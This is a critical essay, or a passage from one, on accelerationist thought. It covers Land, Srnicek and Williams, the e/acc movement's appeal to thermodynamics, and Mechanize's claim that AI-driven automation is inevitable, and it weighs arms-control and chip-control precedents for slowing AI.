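Srnicek and Williams accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They use "speed" to mean doing more and more of the same thing under fixed rules, above all the rule that investment must make a profit. A company that releases a new phone every year is fast in this sense. They say acceleration is also "navigational", meaning that people can explore different directions for technology and choose among them. A society would change direction, for example, if it used the same engineers to shorten the working week.

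Cunningham (2015), in *A Marxist heresy*, objects that steering and speeding up are different things. The physicist's definition of acceleration gives Srnicek and Williams some support, because it includes a car rounding a bend at constant speed. But it also includes a car that is braking. If acceleration means any change of direction or pace, calling yourself an accelerationist doesn't tell anyone whether you want technology to go faster. Cunningham thinks the important term is "repurposing", and he quotes the artist Patricia Reed's joke that a more accurate title would have been "#redesigninfrastructureinstitutionstechnologyideologytowardsotherends".

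In *Escape Velocities*, Williams (2013) explains his break with Land more fully. His plainest reason is that capital, the engine of change in Land's account, has "run dry". Deregulation under Thatcher and Reagan came with a revival of Victorian family values rather than dissolving every social form, and technology served the individual consumer instead of sweeping the individual away. Williams concludes that politics has to produce a radically different society if capital alone won't.

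He also borrows an argument from the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani. Land's singularity depends on computation that builds on its own results, and digital computers work in separate steps and round off their numbers. In a chaotic system such as the weather, even a tiny rounding error eventually makes the forecast useless. Negarestani infers that a process built on computers can't produce the climax Land predicted. This is a poor argument against an intelligence explosion. The limit is real, since if an error doubles every day, one more binary digit of precision adds only one more day of useful forecast, but human forecasters face it too. Good's loop requires each machine to be a better designer than the one before, which it can be without predicting the weather.

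Williams also repeats the philosopher Ray Brassier's objection that Land erases the difference between thinking and everything else that happens. If every process that changes the world counts as a kind of thought, nothing separates good reasoning from bad. Land then has no way to show that his own theory is true and has to rely on the force of his prose.

Williams thinks the most significant criticism concerns freedom. Land wants capital to have negative freedom, meaning freedom from human interference. Williams wants people to have positive freedom, the ability to live by rules they set for themselves instead of obeying impulses or the market. A singularity that nobody steers would not give people this ability, however soon it arrived. That is a good reason not to want Land's future, but it doesn't show that his forecast is wrong, since he never claimed that people would get what they wanted.

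### Less work, and a different kind of human

Srnicek and Williams replaced the singularity with a much more ordinary aim. In their book *Inventing the Future* (2015), they dropped the word "accelerationism", which people kept taking to mean making capitalism worse to provoke a revolution. They demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone, and an end to the belief that people must earn their living by hard work.

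The demands support one another. A basic income lets people turn down bad jobs, so employers have to pay more to fill them, and higher wages make it worth buying machines to do the work. A shorter week shares out the work that remains. Land also saw high wages as a reason to automate, but he has the savings going into more machines, while Srnicek and Williams want people to take them as free time. They cite Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would eventually work only three hours a day. None of this requires a machine more intelligent than people, and voters could reverse most of it.

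Taken literally, Srnicek and Williams's demand for "full automation" includes automating AI research, which could start a loop of AI improving AI that would make their program impossible to direct. They could reply that people should choose which work to automate, which is what they mean by "navigation", but then "full automation" is the wrong name for their goal.

Brassier defends what he calls Prometheanism, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. He sees "no reason to assume a predetermined limit" to what people can achieve or how far they can change themselves. He was answering the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who worried about technologies that erase the boundary between what people make and what nature gives them. Brassier thinks this boundary is arbitrary and left over from theology.

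In *The Labour of the Inhuman*, Negarestani takes the practice of giving reasons and being bound by them to be what makes us human. But good reasons can overturn any picture we have of ourselves, as Copernicus's and Darwin's did. Anyone who accepts the authority of reason therefore has to keep revising what it means to be human, without expecting a final version. He calls this "inhuman" because reason doesn't belong to one species, not because he recommends cruelty.

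In his later book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani treats building an artificial mind as a way to find out what a mind is, and argues that general intelligence depends on language and shared norms. Good had treated intelligence as an ability that a machine could increase by redesigning itself. If Negarestani is right, a machine would also have to take part in a community of reasoners. That community might consist of machines, so his view doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. But it gives him a reason to value one only if the machines reason well, whereas in Land's account competition decides what survives.

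### Does technology need capitalism?

In a 2017 interview with *The Guardian*, Land called the idea that self-propelling technology could be separated from capitalism "a deep theoretical error". In Land's account, technology propels itself because profits pay for the next machines. A government that took over the machines and abolished profits could still use them, but it would have removed what made them improve. In his introduction to accelerationism, published the same year, Land wrote that capital revolutionizes itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could.

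The history of the early microchip is hard to explain if the state only slows capitalism down. Private companies invented the chip, but in 1962 the American government bought practically all the chips on the market, at about $50 each, for missiles and for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft. By 1968 the average price had fallen to a little over $2, and the government's share of the market to roughly 37%. The government, which didn't need to make a profit, had paid for the technology through the years when few ordinary customers would have.

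Later events support Land. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and the Apollo landings ended in 1972. Chips kept improving because by then other customers were paying for each new generation. The same public program had supported both technologies, but only the one with a market kept going without it. Williams regrets the decline of the American and Soviet space programs and blames it on political pressure and budget cuts. But a technology that depends on political support will always be vulnerable to these, and a left-wing government would have to find a way around them.

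Left-wing accelerationists' favorite example is Project Cybersyn, which the British cybernetician Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile between 1971 and 1973. It had four parts: a network of telex machines, software that checked factories' performance, a simulator of the economy, and an operations room. Factories sent in production figures by telex, and a mainframe computer compared them with expected values. If the figures looked wrong, the factory had a chance to fix the problem before it went to a higher level. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and direct the trucks that were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

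Srnicek and Williams say that Cybersyn failed because of the political and technological constraints of its time. That is fair as far as the coup goes. The strike also showed that a government could quickly repurpose ordinary office equipment on a small scale. But Cybersyn coordinated existing factories, and it ran too briefly to show whether planners could keep technology improving for decades. The longer Soviet record is discouraging. Soviet engineers designed capable computers of their own, but at the end of the 1960s their government chose to copy IBM's.

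Land is therefore wrong if he means that technology has to begin in a market or that people can't redirect it afterward. He has a stronger case about improvement that continues by itself. This is a problem for the left accelerationists, because they promised that technology would advance faster after capitalism, and neither Apollo nor Cybersyn is evidence that it would.

### Who would do the repurposing?

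Cunningham's more basic question is who would carry out the plan. Srnicek and Williams call for a Promethean mastery of society, but he can't tell who would exercise it. They mention rebuilding class power and an "ecology of organisations", but their left-wing Mont Pelerin Society sounds to him like government by experts. They also write that secrecy and hierarchy have a place in politics and that real democracy is collective self-mastery rather than voting or assemblies, which should worry anyone who expects to be subject to the plan.

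They could reply that nobody knows in advance who will make a large political change, and that the free-market thinkers had no mass movement behind them in 1947 either. But those thinkers offered businesses and governments something they could use, and it isn't obvious that anyone as powerful wants to move beyond capitalism. The more modest demands have done better without needing such backers. In a British trial in 2022, 61 employers shortened the working week without cutting pay, and most kept the change.

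Cunningham also finds the movement nostalgic, though it claims to look to the future. Its models are Soviet planning, Cybersyn and the space race, so the future it imagines looks a lot like the one people expected around 1970. An old example isn't necessarily a bad one, and planners now have far better computers than Beer had. But that answers the criticism only if slow computers caused the earlier projects to fail, and Cybersyn ended because the army took power in Chile.

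Cunningham's best objection is that companies shape technology as they develop it, so there may be no useful technology that can be separated from capitalism. A network that executes trades a fraction of a second before a rival's has little value in an economy without rival traders, but a system for tracking parcels could serve almost anyone. Cunningham accepts that existing technology isn't capitalist "through and through", and that any socialist future would have to reuse some of it. The remaining disagreement is about many particular machines, which people would have to judge one at a time.

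Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim's *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022) mainly criticizes the philosophers. They argue that if humans have no stable nature and any picture of them is open to revision, constant revision becomes the goal and the welfare of actual people no longer matters. Humans become as dispensable as they are for Land. Noys's *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) endorses another of their criticisms, that accelerationists and their ecological opponents both rely on myth. Casting technology as Prometheus makes it harder to ask who controls it.

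Brassier can answer that refusing to fix limits beforehand is different from approving every change, and Negarestani that each revision needs good reasons. But it is unclear what counts as a good reason. If a change has to be acceptable to the people who undergo it, their interests are a fixed standard, which is close to what Fluss and Frim want. Otherwise, Fluss and Frim's objection stands. Srnicek and Williams's later program largely avoids the objection, since a shorter working week and a basic income make sense only for beings who need rest and money.

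### From manifesto to map

In November 2025, Noys wrote that few left accelerationists remained, while right-wing accelerationism persisted in effective accelerationism and among violent extremists. He thinks the left-wing movement failed because it responded to other people's fear of technology with enthusiasm and never examined the technology closely. He adds that large language models have made the movement's questions about machines replacing people more pressing. Noys has been a critic from the beginning, so he is not neutral, but Srnicek's own work has since moved toward the kind of examination Noys says was missing.

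Srnicek's latest book, *Silicon Empires*, is about who owns AI. *AI interregnum* (Cerkez, 2026) reports that the book divides the industry into hardware, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. Nvidia has held up to 92% of the market for the main AI chips, and three companies have about 64% of the cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023. Large companies also gain what Srnicek calls "control without ownership", for instance by hiring away a start-up's staff without buying the company. The publisher's description in Progressive Geographies' *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2025) presents AI as likely to consolidate Big Tech's power, not disrupt it.

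These figures are awkward for Srnicek. In the 2013 manifesto, he and Williams treated monopoly as a sign that capitalism was holding technology back, yet some of the world's largest companies have paid for its fastest advance. The figures fit Land's view better, though not all of them do. Public Seminar (2026) describes how OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google have changed their policies since early 2024 to allow more cooperation with the American military, and calls this fusion with the state a marked departure from Silicon Valley's old free-market ideals.

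Srnicek also thinks China may do better than the United States in the long run. Cerkez explains that Srnicek follows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than from inventing it first. China's strategy favors spreading the technology, while the American strategy favors inventing it. Ding's argument fits electricity well, because an early lead in generators did not help anyone improve generators faster and faster.

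Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) notes that Srnicek doesn't directly answer who would win a race to human-level AI and offers "a map of the terrain" instead. But his preference for spreading technology over inventing it depends on there being no intelligence explosion, at least not soon. If AI research started to accelerate itself, a small lead in invention could grow quickly and matter more than years of adoption.

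## What does effective accelerationism expect, and does physics support it?

In 2022, long after Srnicek and Williams had stopped using the word "accelerationism", a few pseudonymous Twitter users revived it, this time to defend free markets. In May of that year, an account called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several people replied by asking what it was, and Jezos admits the announcement was partly a joke. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

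In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and two filmmakers, Verdon said he had felt watched at Google, so he chose a name that would make people look for him at Amazon. He talked about the future of civilization in Twitter's live audio rooms, where he met the pseudonymous user bayeslord. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a later conversation, he recalls that the group bonded by mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

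Verdon also told Manifold that Twitter rewarded extreme opinions, so he played a character at the opposite extreme from the AI safety movement. Some of his posts may therefore not reflect his views. But he does seem to believe the argument from physics, because he repeated it at length four years later, when his identity was public.

### From heat to markets

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, using two terms from thermodynamics. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as turning a wheel or building a molecule. Entropy measures, roughly, how many ways a system's atoms could be arranged without a noticeable difference. When a log burns, the total energy stays the same, but free energy falls and entropy rises, because there are vastly more ways to spread energy through warm air than to store it in wood.

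The first step comes from Jeremy England, a physicist then at MIT. He proposed that when an outside source keeps feeding energy into matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat, a process he called dissipative adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

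They then treat everything from bacteria to stock markets as examples of the same process. Organisms that copy themselves use up more free energy, so evolution is a special case of this process. Intelligence is a faster version because it lets a creature find new resources within its own lifetime. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism steers resources to the meta-organisms useful to civilization. They conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land.

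Verdon measures progress with the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 and which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilization uses energy on the scale of a planet, a Type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization uses that of its galaxy. In Carl Sagan's later version, each step of 0.1 means ten times as much power. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which puts it at roughly 0.73.

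Jezos and bayeslord conclude that people should help this process along, which they call following the "will of the universe". Verdon likewise advises individuals to find the work that would do most to move civilization up the Kardashev scale. He says this is why he left quantum computing to found Extropic, which designs energy-efficient chips for AI.

### A smooth singularity

Near the end of the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord say they want to speed up the arrival of the process's "asymptotic limit". They identify this limit with the technocapital singularity, a phrase borrowed from Land. An asymptotic limit is something a process keeps approaching and may never reach. They give no date for the singularity and no reason to expect growth to become infinite.

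By 2026 Verdon had moved further from the idea of an explosion. He told Manifold that the arrival of human-level AI is a "coordinate singularity", a break produced by the way something is measured rather than by the thing itself. For example, all lines of longitude meet at the North Pole, so a traveler there has no single longitude, but the ice is as smooth as anywhere else. Similarly, time seems to a distant observer to stop at the edge of a black hole, but somebody falling in would cross the edge without noticing. Verdon thinks human-level AI looks like a break in history only because people measure intelligence along human dimensions.

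He expects AI to go on to master everyday physics, then biology, then matter at the quantum scale. Before that, he thinks there may be "a bit of an S-curve", because a limited number of reactors can power today's chips. He says people who expected human-level AI to improve itself overnight ignored the thermodynamic limits of computing.

Vinge compared the singularity to the center of a black hole, where prediction fails. Verdon's comparison to the edge of a black hole is more modest, but it is less reassuring than he seems to intend. He says himself that the edge is the point of no return, and a change can be irreversible even if it feels gradual to everyone living through it.

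The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes bolder claims in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He predicts an "intelligence takeoff", though he never uses the word "singularity", and wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward so that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true. His list of the movement's "patron saints" includes Jezos, bayeslord, Kurzweil and Land.

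### Who the machine works for

Andreessen takes the idea of the techno-capital machine from Land, who thought people were only its temporary hosts. Andreessen instead writes that "the techno-capital machine works for us", and he hopes it will support 50 billion people or more.

His argument that they will all have jobs uses the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine writes a report in one minute and cooks a meal in two, while a person needs an hour for either. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up two reports for every meal it cooks, and the person gives up only one. Both can therefore gain if the person cooks and trades meals for the machine's reports.

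Andreessen says this guarantees high employment whatever the level of technology, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Nobody will pay the person more for an hour's cooking than it costs to run the machine for two minutes, and if that is ten cents, the person earns at most ten cents an hour. Horses could still pull plows after farmers bought tractors, but their work was soon worth less than their hay, and farmers kept far fewer of them. People can own machines and vote, so they may do much better than horses. That depends on who owns the machines and what governments do, which can't be predicted from Ricardo's principle.

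Verdon's position falls between Land's and Andreessen's. He and bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. In the interview he said he expects some humans to stay as they are and slowly die out, others to change their genes with AI's help, and others to merge with machines. He also expects some machines to have no connection to humans at all. He hopes that people and machines will benefit each other.

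Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argues that the movement, if it takes AI seriously, aims to hasten humanity's replacement and extinction. A defender quoted in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls this kind of accusation a smear, because Verdon has said that a world with less consciousness would have less value. But the consciousness he has in mind need not be human, which weakens the defense.

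He and bayeslord also say people need not worry about intelligent machines that feel nothing, because such machines would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. They give no calculation, and it is unclear how one could be done. If experience uses energy and adds nothing to performance, the unfeeling machine has the advantage.

### What England's equations show

In an early paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) derived the least heat that anything must give off when it copies itself. The minimum is higher for things that copy themselves faster and for things that last longer, because both make the process harder to reverse. He applied this to an *E. coli* bacterium that divides every 20 minutes and whose protein bonds would take about 600 years to break down by themselves. The bacterium gave off less than three times the minimum (less than six times in the version published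 the following year).

England admired the bacterium for giving off so little heat. In his account, fast-growing, durable things must release a minimum amount of heat, but his result doesn't favor organisms that waste more energy than they need to. Sometimes the reaction doesn't supply enough energy to meet that minimum. He estimated that a DNA molecule copying itself as fast as one laboratory strand of RNA would have to release about 16 kilocalories per mole, but the reaction supplies only about 10.

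The word "exponentially" in the *Notes* comes from a result by the chemist Gavin Crooks:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat a process releases, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. If a process releases ten times kT in heat, it is about 22,000 times as likely as the same process in reverse. That explains why eggs break but never reassemble. The equation compares a process with its own reversal, but Jezos and bayeslord use it to compare two different futures. Extra heat can make a change harder to undo without making it more likely to happen.

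England and two colleagues did compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two outcomes a system is more likely to reach from the same starting point:

ln(P₁/P₂) = ΔS + ΔR + ΔQ − ΔF

Each Δ is the difference in a quantity between the two outcomes. S is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. R measures how likely the system is to go back, and it is high when no large barrier blocks the return. Q is now the average heat released, in units of kT, and F corrects for how much that heat varies between runs.

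If the other three terms stay the same, more heat makes an outcome more likely, and an advantage of 5 in Q makes it about 150 times as likely as its rival. If a barrier also lowers R by 8, the total is −3, and the outcome is only about one-twentieth as likely as its rival, even though it releases more heat. A library would release a lot of heat if it burned, but most libraries stand for centuries because paper needs a flame to get over the barrier.

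Perunov and colleagues argued for a general tendency, not a law. They studied particles pushed by an outside force in surroundings at one constant temperature, and illustrated the idea with simple models of random hopping. Later, Kachman, Owen and England simulated a toy chemistry and found structures that absorbed an unusual amount of work. But *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) still describes dissipative adaptation as "somewhat controversial", partly because a path can be more likely than its reversal without being more likely than other paths. And *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) reports that some driven systems seek energy while others avoid it, which is the opposite of what e/acc needs.

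England's work therefore supports the limited claim that, under some conditions, matter driven by an outside source of energy can organize itself in ways that absorb that energy well. Nobody has calculated the four terms for a company or a civilization, and it isn't clear that anybody could. Jezos and bayeslord are using an analogy when they apply the idea to markets.

The analogy is also weak because companies have to pay for energy, so competition rewards the ones that need less of it. The United States used about as much energy in 2023 as in 2000, while its output grew by around 60%. This is partly because factories moved abroad, and a defender can fairly point out that the world still uses more energy nearly every year. People who can light a room more cheaply often light more rooms, but they do so because they want light, which economics explains without thermodynamics.

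### Why help the universe?

Even if physics showed that the universe favors civilizations that use more energy, people would still have to decide whether they wanted that future. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy tends to rise, does guarantee that everybody's body will break down eventually, but that is no reason to let it happen sooner.

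Verdon usually answers that resistance is futile. In an interview with Manifold, he said that people can't stop progress and can only avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way. Like Land, he then has no obvious reason to promote progress. His appeal to suffering is also odd, since he says in the same interview that from the standpoint of physics, suffering is "not even an objective thing".

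His better answer is that living, thinking matter is extremely rare and precious, and that a civilization needs energy and technology to protect it. Many people who reject e/acc would agree. But calling that matter precious is a value judgment that he adds to the physics. Thermodynamics can then only help in choosing the means of protecting it, and may well be a reason to go carefully.

Verdon argues for leaving ordinary human values behind. He says pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, and that people who chase these signals end up with slot machines and drugs. He would replace them with something physicists can measure, and he compares his critics to the people who scolded Galileo for denying that the Earth was at the center of the universe. Scientists can measure both energy and weight objectively, but physics gives no reason to care about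 one rather than the other.

### Energy as a measure of worth

Kardashev was thinking about which radio signals from other civilizations astronomers might detect. A large energy supply makes a civilization easier to find, but not necessarily better. A forest fire releases in days the energy that trees stored over decades. Even a black rock in the sun turns all the light it absorbs into heat, which is as much heat as any forest could produce from the same light.

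Verdon can reply that he counts only the energy a system uses to maintain itself and grow, and that he also counts how long it lasts. These criteria rule out the rock, and the fire once it has burned through its fuel. But they include the cancer cells that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks in 1951, which laboratories have kept growing for 75 years since her death.

On a scale of energy use, greater efficiency also counts as a decline. A town that switches to LED bulbs moves down the scale because it gets the same light for about a sixth of the energy. Verdon plainly doesn't see efficiency as a step backward, since his own company hopes to get 10,000 times more intelligence out of each watt. In the interview, he admired the human brain for running on 20 watts and guessed that a leading AI model needs about a megawatt, which would make the model equal to 50,000 brains if energy use were the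 only measure.

He avoids this result by multiplying the two quantities. A civilization's power in watts, times the intelligence it gets from each watt, gives its total intelligence, which he calls "the ultimate good". That is a more sensible goal than burning fuel, but energy is now only one factor in it. His claim that intelligence matters most is philosophical, much like Land's, because the equations of thermodynamics have no term for intelligence.

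Physics limits how far energy use can grow. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiply it by 1,000. The average American uses about nine kilowatts, so 1,000 times that for eight billion people is roughly 70,000 trillion watts, more than half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so on a simple estimate the planet would warm by around 30°C. Andreessen recommends nuclear power because it produces no carbon emissions, but the reactors' heat alone would cause this warming.

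Verdon proposes putting computers in orbit around the Sun. That would remove the limit for machines, but not for people who wanted to use as much energy on Earth. Even in space, exponential growth could not last. If a civilization spread in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow with the cube of time. That volume would be growing by 0.3% a year after 1,000 years, and by 0.03% a year after 10,000 years. The percentage growth rate would keep falling, whereas in a singularity it would rise. Physics leaves room for an enormous amount of growth, but it does not support driving energy to infinity.

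### Variety and disaster

The *Notes* uses a theorem from biology to argue against regulation. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the inherited variation in fitness. If half the bacteria in a flask grow by 10% an hour and the other half by 20%, the faster half takes over and the average growth rate rises. If they all grow by 15%, selection can't raise the average. Jezos and bayeslord infer that central control, which makes everyone do things the same way, slows a civilization's adaptation.

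This is a good argument for most products, and it doesn't need the thermodynamics. Nobody knew in advance which search engine or vaccine design would work best, so it helped that people tried many. But selection improves a population only if the failures leave the rest alive. If one variant can kill the whole population, adding more variants makes that outcome more likely.

Hsu raised this objection in the interview, suggesting that people who fear AI would accept as much variety as possible if they could keep the risk of a disaster for humans very low. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because the great breakthroughs are also extreme and unpredictable events. But engineers make it routinely. They test new jet engines on the ground, where an explosion won't kill passengers, and jet engines have kept improving. It is much less certain that anyone could test a very capable AI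 as safely. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes Verdon as giving an AI catastrophe a zero or near-zero probability. If he were right, the objection would lose its force, but neither his thermodynamics nor Fisher's theorem gives a reason to think he is.

He does take seriously the danger that a single AI, company or country could get so far ahead that it can dominate everybody else. To prevent this, he wants open-source models and widely owned computers. He told Manifold that he used to favor pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is important, and that regulators might eventually control one broad setting, as the Federal Reserve controls interest rates. For now, he would prefer no regulation of AI.

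His worst case is a world government that controls the only powerful AI and uses it to manage what people think. "I would rather die than let that outcome happen," he said. He expects such a government to stifle progress, but it might instead build reactors faster than any democracy and climb the Kardashev scale. His objection that this is "no way to live" would still apply, because it doesn't depend on physics.

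## Could anyone steer or stop a singularity?

Verdon says that people can't stop progress, and Land thinks capitalism defeats anyone who tries. Verdon relies on physics that doesn't support his claim, and Land defines capital so that it can't fail. *The Future of AI Is Already Written* makes a better case for inevitability, based on economics and the history of invention. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil wrote the 2025 essay for Mechanize, the company they founded to automate every job in the economy. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by another technological determinist, quotes their comparison of humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". In this comparison, people can put up barriers, but these will "only delay the inevitable".

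### Why slowing down might be impossible

Mechanize's founders expect AI that replaces workers to be worth much more than AI that assists them. They predict that companies that build AI to replace workers will outgrow those that don't, and that a country that refuses it will soon fall far behind. They conclude that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to do it, as quoted in Luke Drago's critical reply, *Technocalvinism*.

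A company that fears AI can still reason this way. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of a good result if it moves quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. By those estimates, stopping alone would make a good result less likely. But every rival can make the same calculation, believing itself to be the safest, so they all keep going even though at most one of them can be right.

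Mechanize's second argument is that inventions arrive when conditions allow, regardless of who the inventors are. Kevin Kelly gives many examples in *Progression of the Inevitable*. The electric telegraph had five inventors, photography had four, and inventors in England and America produced typewriters at about the same time. Kelly (2010) inferred that if history restarted, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. Mechanize's founders add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and the number zero. They also estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. On this view, if an engineer refuses to build something, someone else will build it at about the same time and get the credit.

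Everyone able to break a ban would also have to agree to it. StanislavKrym quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies might reach the same point within a year.

Land thinks it is too late even to discuss the matter, because thinking takes time and faster change leaves less of it. In his 2017 essay, which Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reproduces in part, he calls acceleration a "brake failure" and writes that "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." When people say they have to do something, he imagines accelerationism replying "You're finally saying that now?" (quoted in Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch*, 2019).

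The simulations by Li and colleagues give Land some support, since an observer gets little warning if progress comes in a few large jumps. But that is a reason to decide in advance when to stop. Long before any crash, a stock exchange sets how far prices must fall before trading halts, so nobody has to decide quickly during the crash.

### What repeated invention proves

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. They worked independently, but they lived in the same country, read about the same experiments and hoped to sell to the same customers. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, people would still have had one. Cases like this are good evidence that one person can't prevent an invention once the knowledge and the market exist. They leave open whether a whole society could prevent it, for instance by abolishing the market.

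Lists of this kind also leave out everything people could have built but never did, because nobody can list those things. (Kelly's list includes the prediction of Neptune, a planet that existed before anyone predicted it.) Drago's best counterexample is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys, and the Maya built a nearly straight causeway more than sixty miles long, but neither used carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull them, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

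A determinist can answer that the Spanish brought carts and that Mexico City is now full of cars. But anyone who gives this answer concedes that a society can go without a useful technology for centuries, which would be enough time for anyone worried about AI. Mexico could do without carts partly because its neighbors had none either, so the example is evidence against Mechanize's claim about invention but doesn't weaken the argument from competition.

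Drago also disputes that the timing of AI's arrival was predetermined. Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. He thinks choices like these brought advanced AI decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, but a company that cared only about profit might have chosen differently.

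Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to invent virtual reality, rejects the idea that technology creates itself. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he argues that a society that believes in human agency can have an economy in which people earn their own living and shape their own lives. He thinks a society that believes in technological determinism will end up denying people influence and dignity. This is a reason to want people to be in charge, but a determinist would reply that it doesn't show they can be. Lanier's stronger point is that people do the work of creating technology. Land would agree, but he would add that they can't refuse for long, because competitors replace those who do. A case in which people gave up something valuable together and kept to it would count against Land.

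### Two weapons

Mechanize's founders grant that governments have held back nuclear power, the most familiar case of restraint, but say this was easy because people could burn coal and gas instead. They would rather test human control on technologies that have no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

The history of nuclear weapons shows that countries can show restraint even when a weapon offers an overwhelming military advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between fifteen and twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. No great power has given them up, as Mechanize's founders point out, but South Africa built six bombs and took them apart around 1990, and many countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s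 to about 12,000.

Biological weapons turned out differently. The United States ended its program in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned such weapons everywhere but provided no inspectors. The United States kept to the treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Russian government admitted to the program only in 1992.

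A determinist could say that the Americans gave up biological weapons because they already had nuclear ones. Drago objects that this kind of reply makes the theory impossible to refute, because determinists can say afterwards that anything people gave up wasn't decisive. His objection is fair about history but less so about AI, because Mechanize's founders say in advance that AI is decisive. The founders would be wrong if people held AI back for decades.

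The two weapons differ mostly in what it takes to make them. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large plant to produce, and inspectors can visit such a plant and satellites can often find it. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. But states restrained both weapons only after building them, so neither example is encouraging about preventing a technology before anyone has it.

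### Who holds the chips

Advanced AI is more like nuclear weapons than biological ones, in that few organizations can build it. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. A handful of companies train the best models, in enormous data centers that draw as much power as a city. A ban would therefore need the consent of the American and Chinese governments, a few of their allies and perhaps a dozen companies. That would be very hard to get, but it is far less than getting everyone to agree.

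Drago expects a few companies to control both the computing clusters and the best models, which he considers dangerous because they could also take most of the wealth. He wants cheap models that small groups can run on their own machines. That would spread power, but it would also make AI harder to stop, because an agreement among a dozen companies would do little once thousands of people could train a dangerous model.

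Control over chips could hold back the most advanced models for some years, but it would have to become much stricter to hold back any given level of ability permanently. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of recent progress implies that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hasn't fallen like that. Control over chips also can't recover a model that somebody has already published.

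### Hastening what is certain

If the outcome is certain, it is odd to urge people to work for it. Drago points out that Marx called revolution a law of history and then wrote a famous pamphlet to start one, and that Calvin believed God had already chosen whom to save but preached constantly anyway. Drago suspects that Mechanize calls its future inevitable because it needs to recruit engineers. (His own company builds AI that is meant to help individual people compete, so he has something to sell too.)

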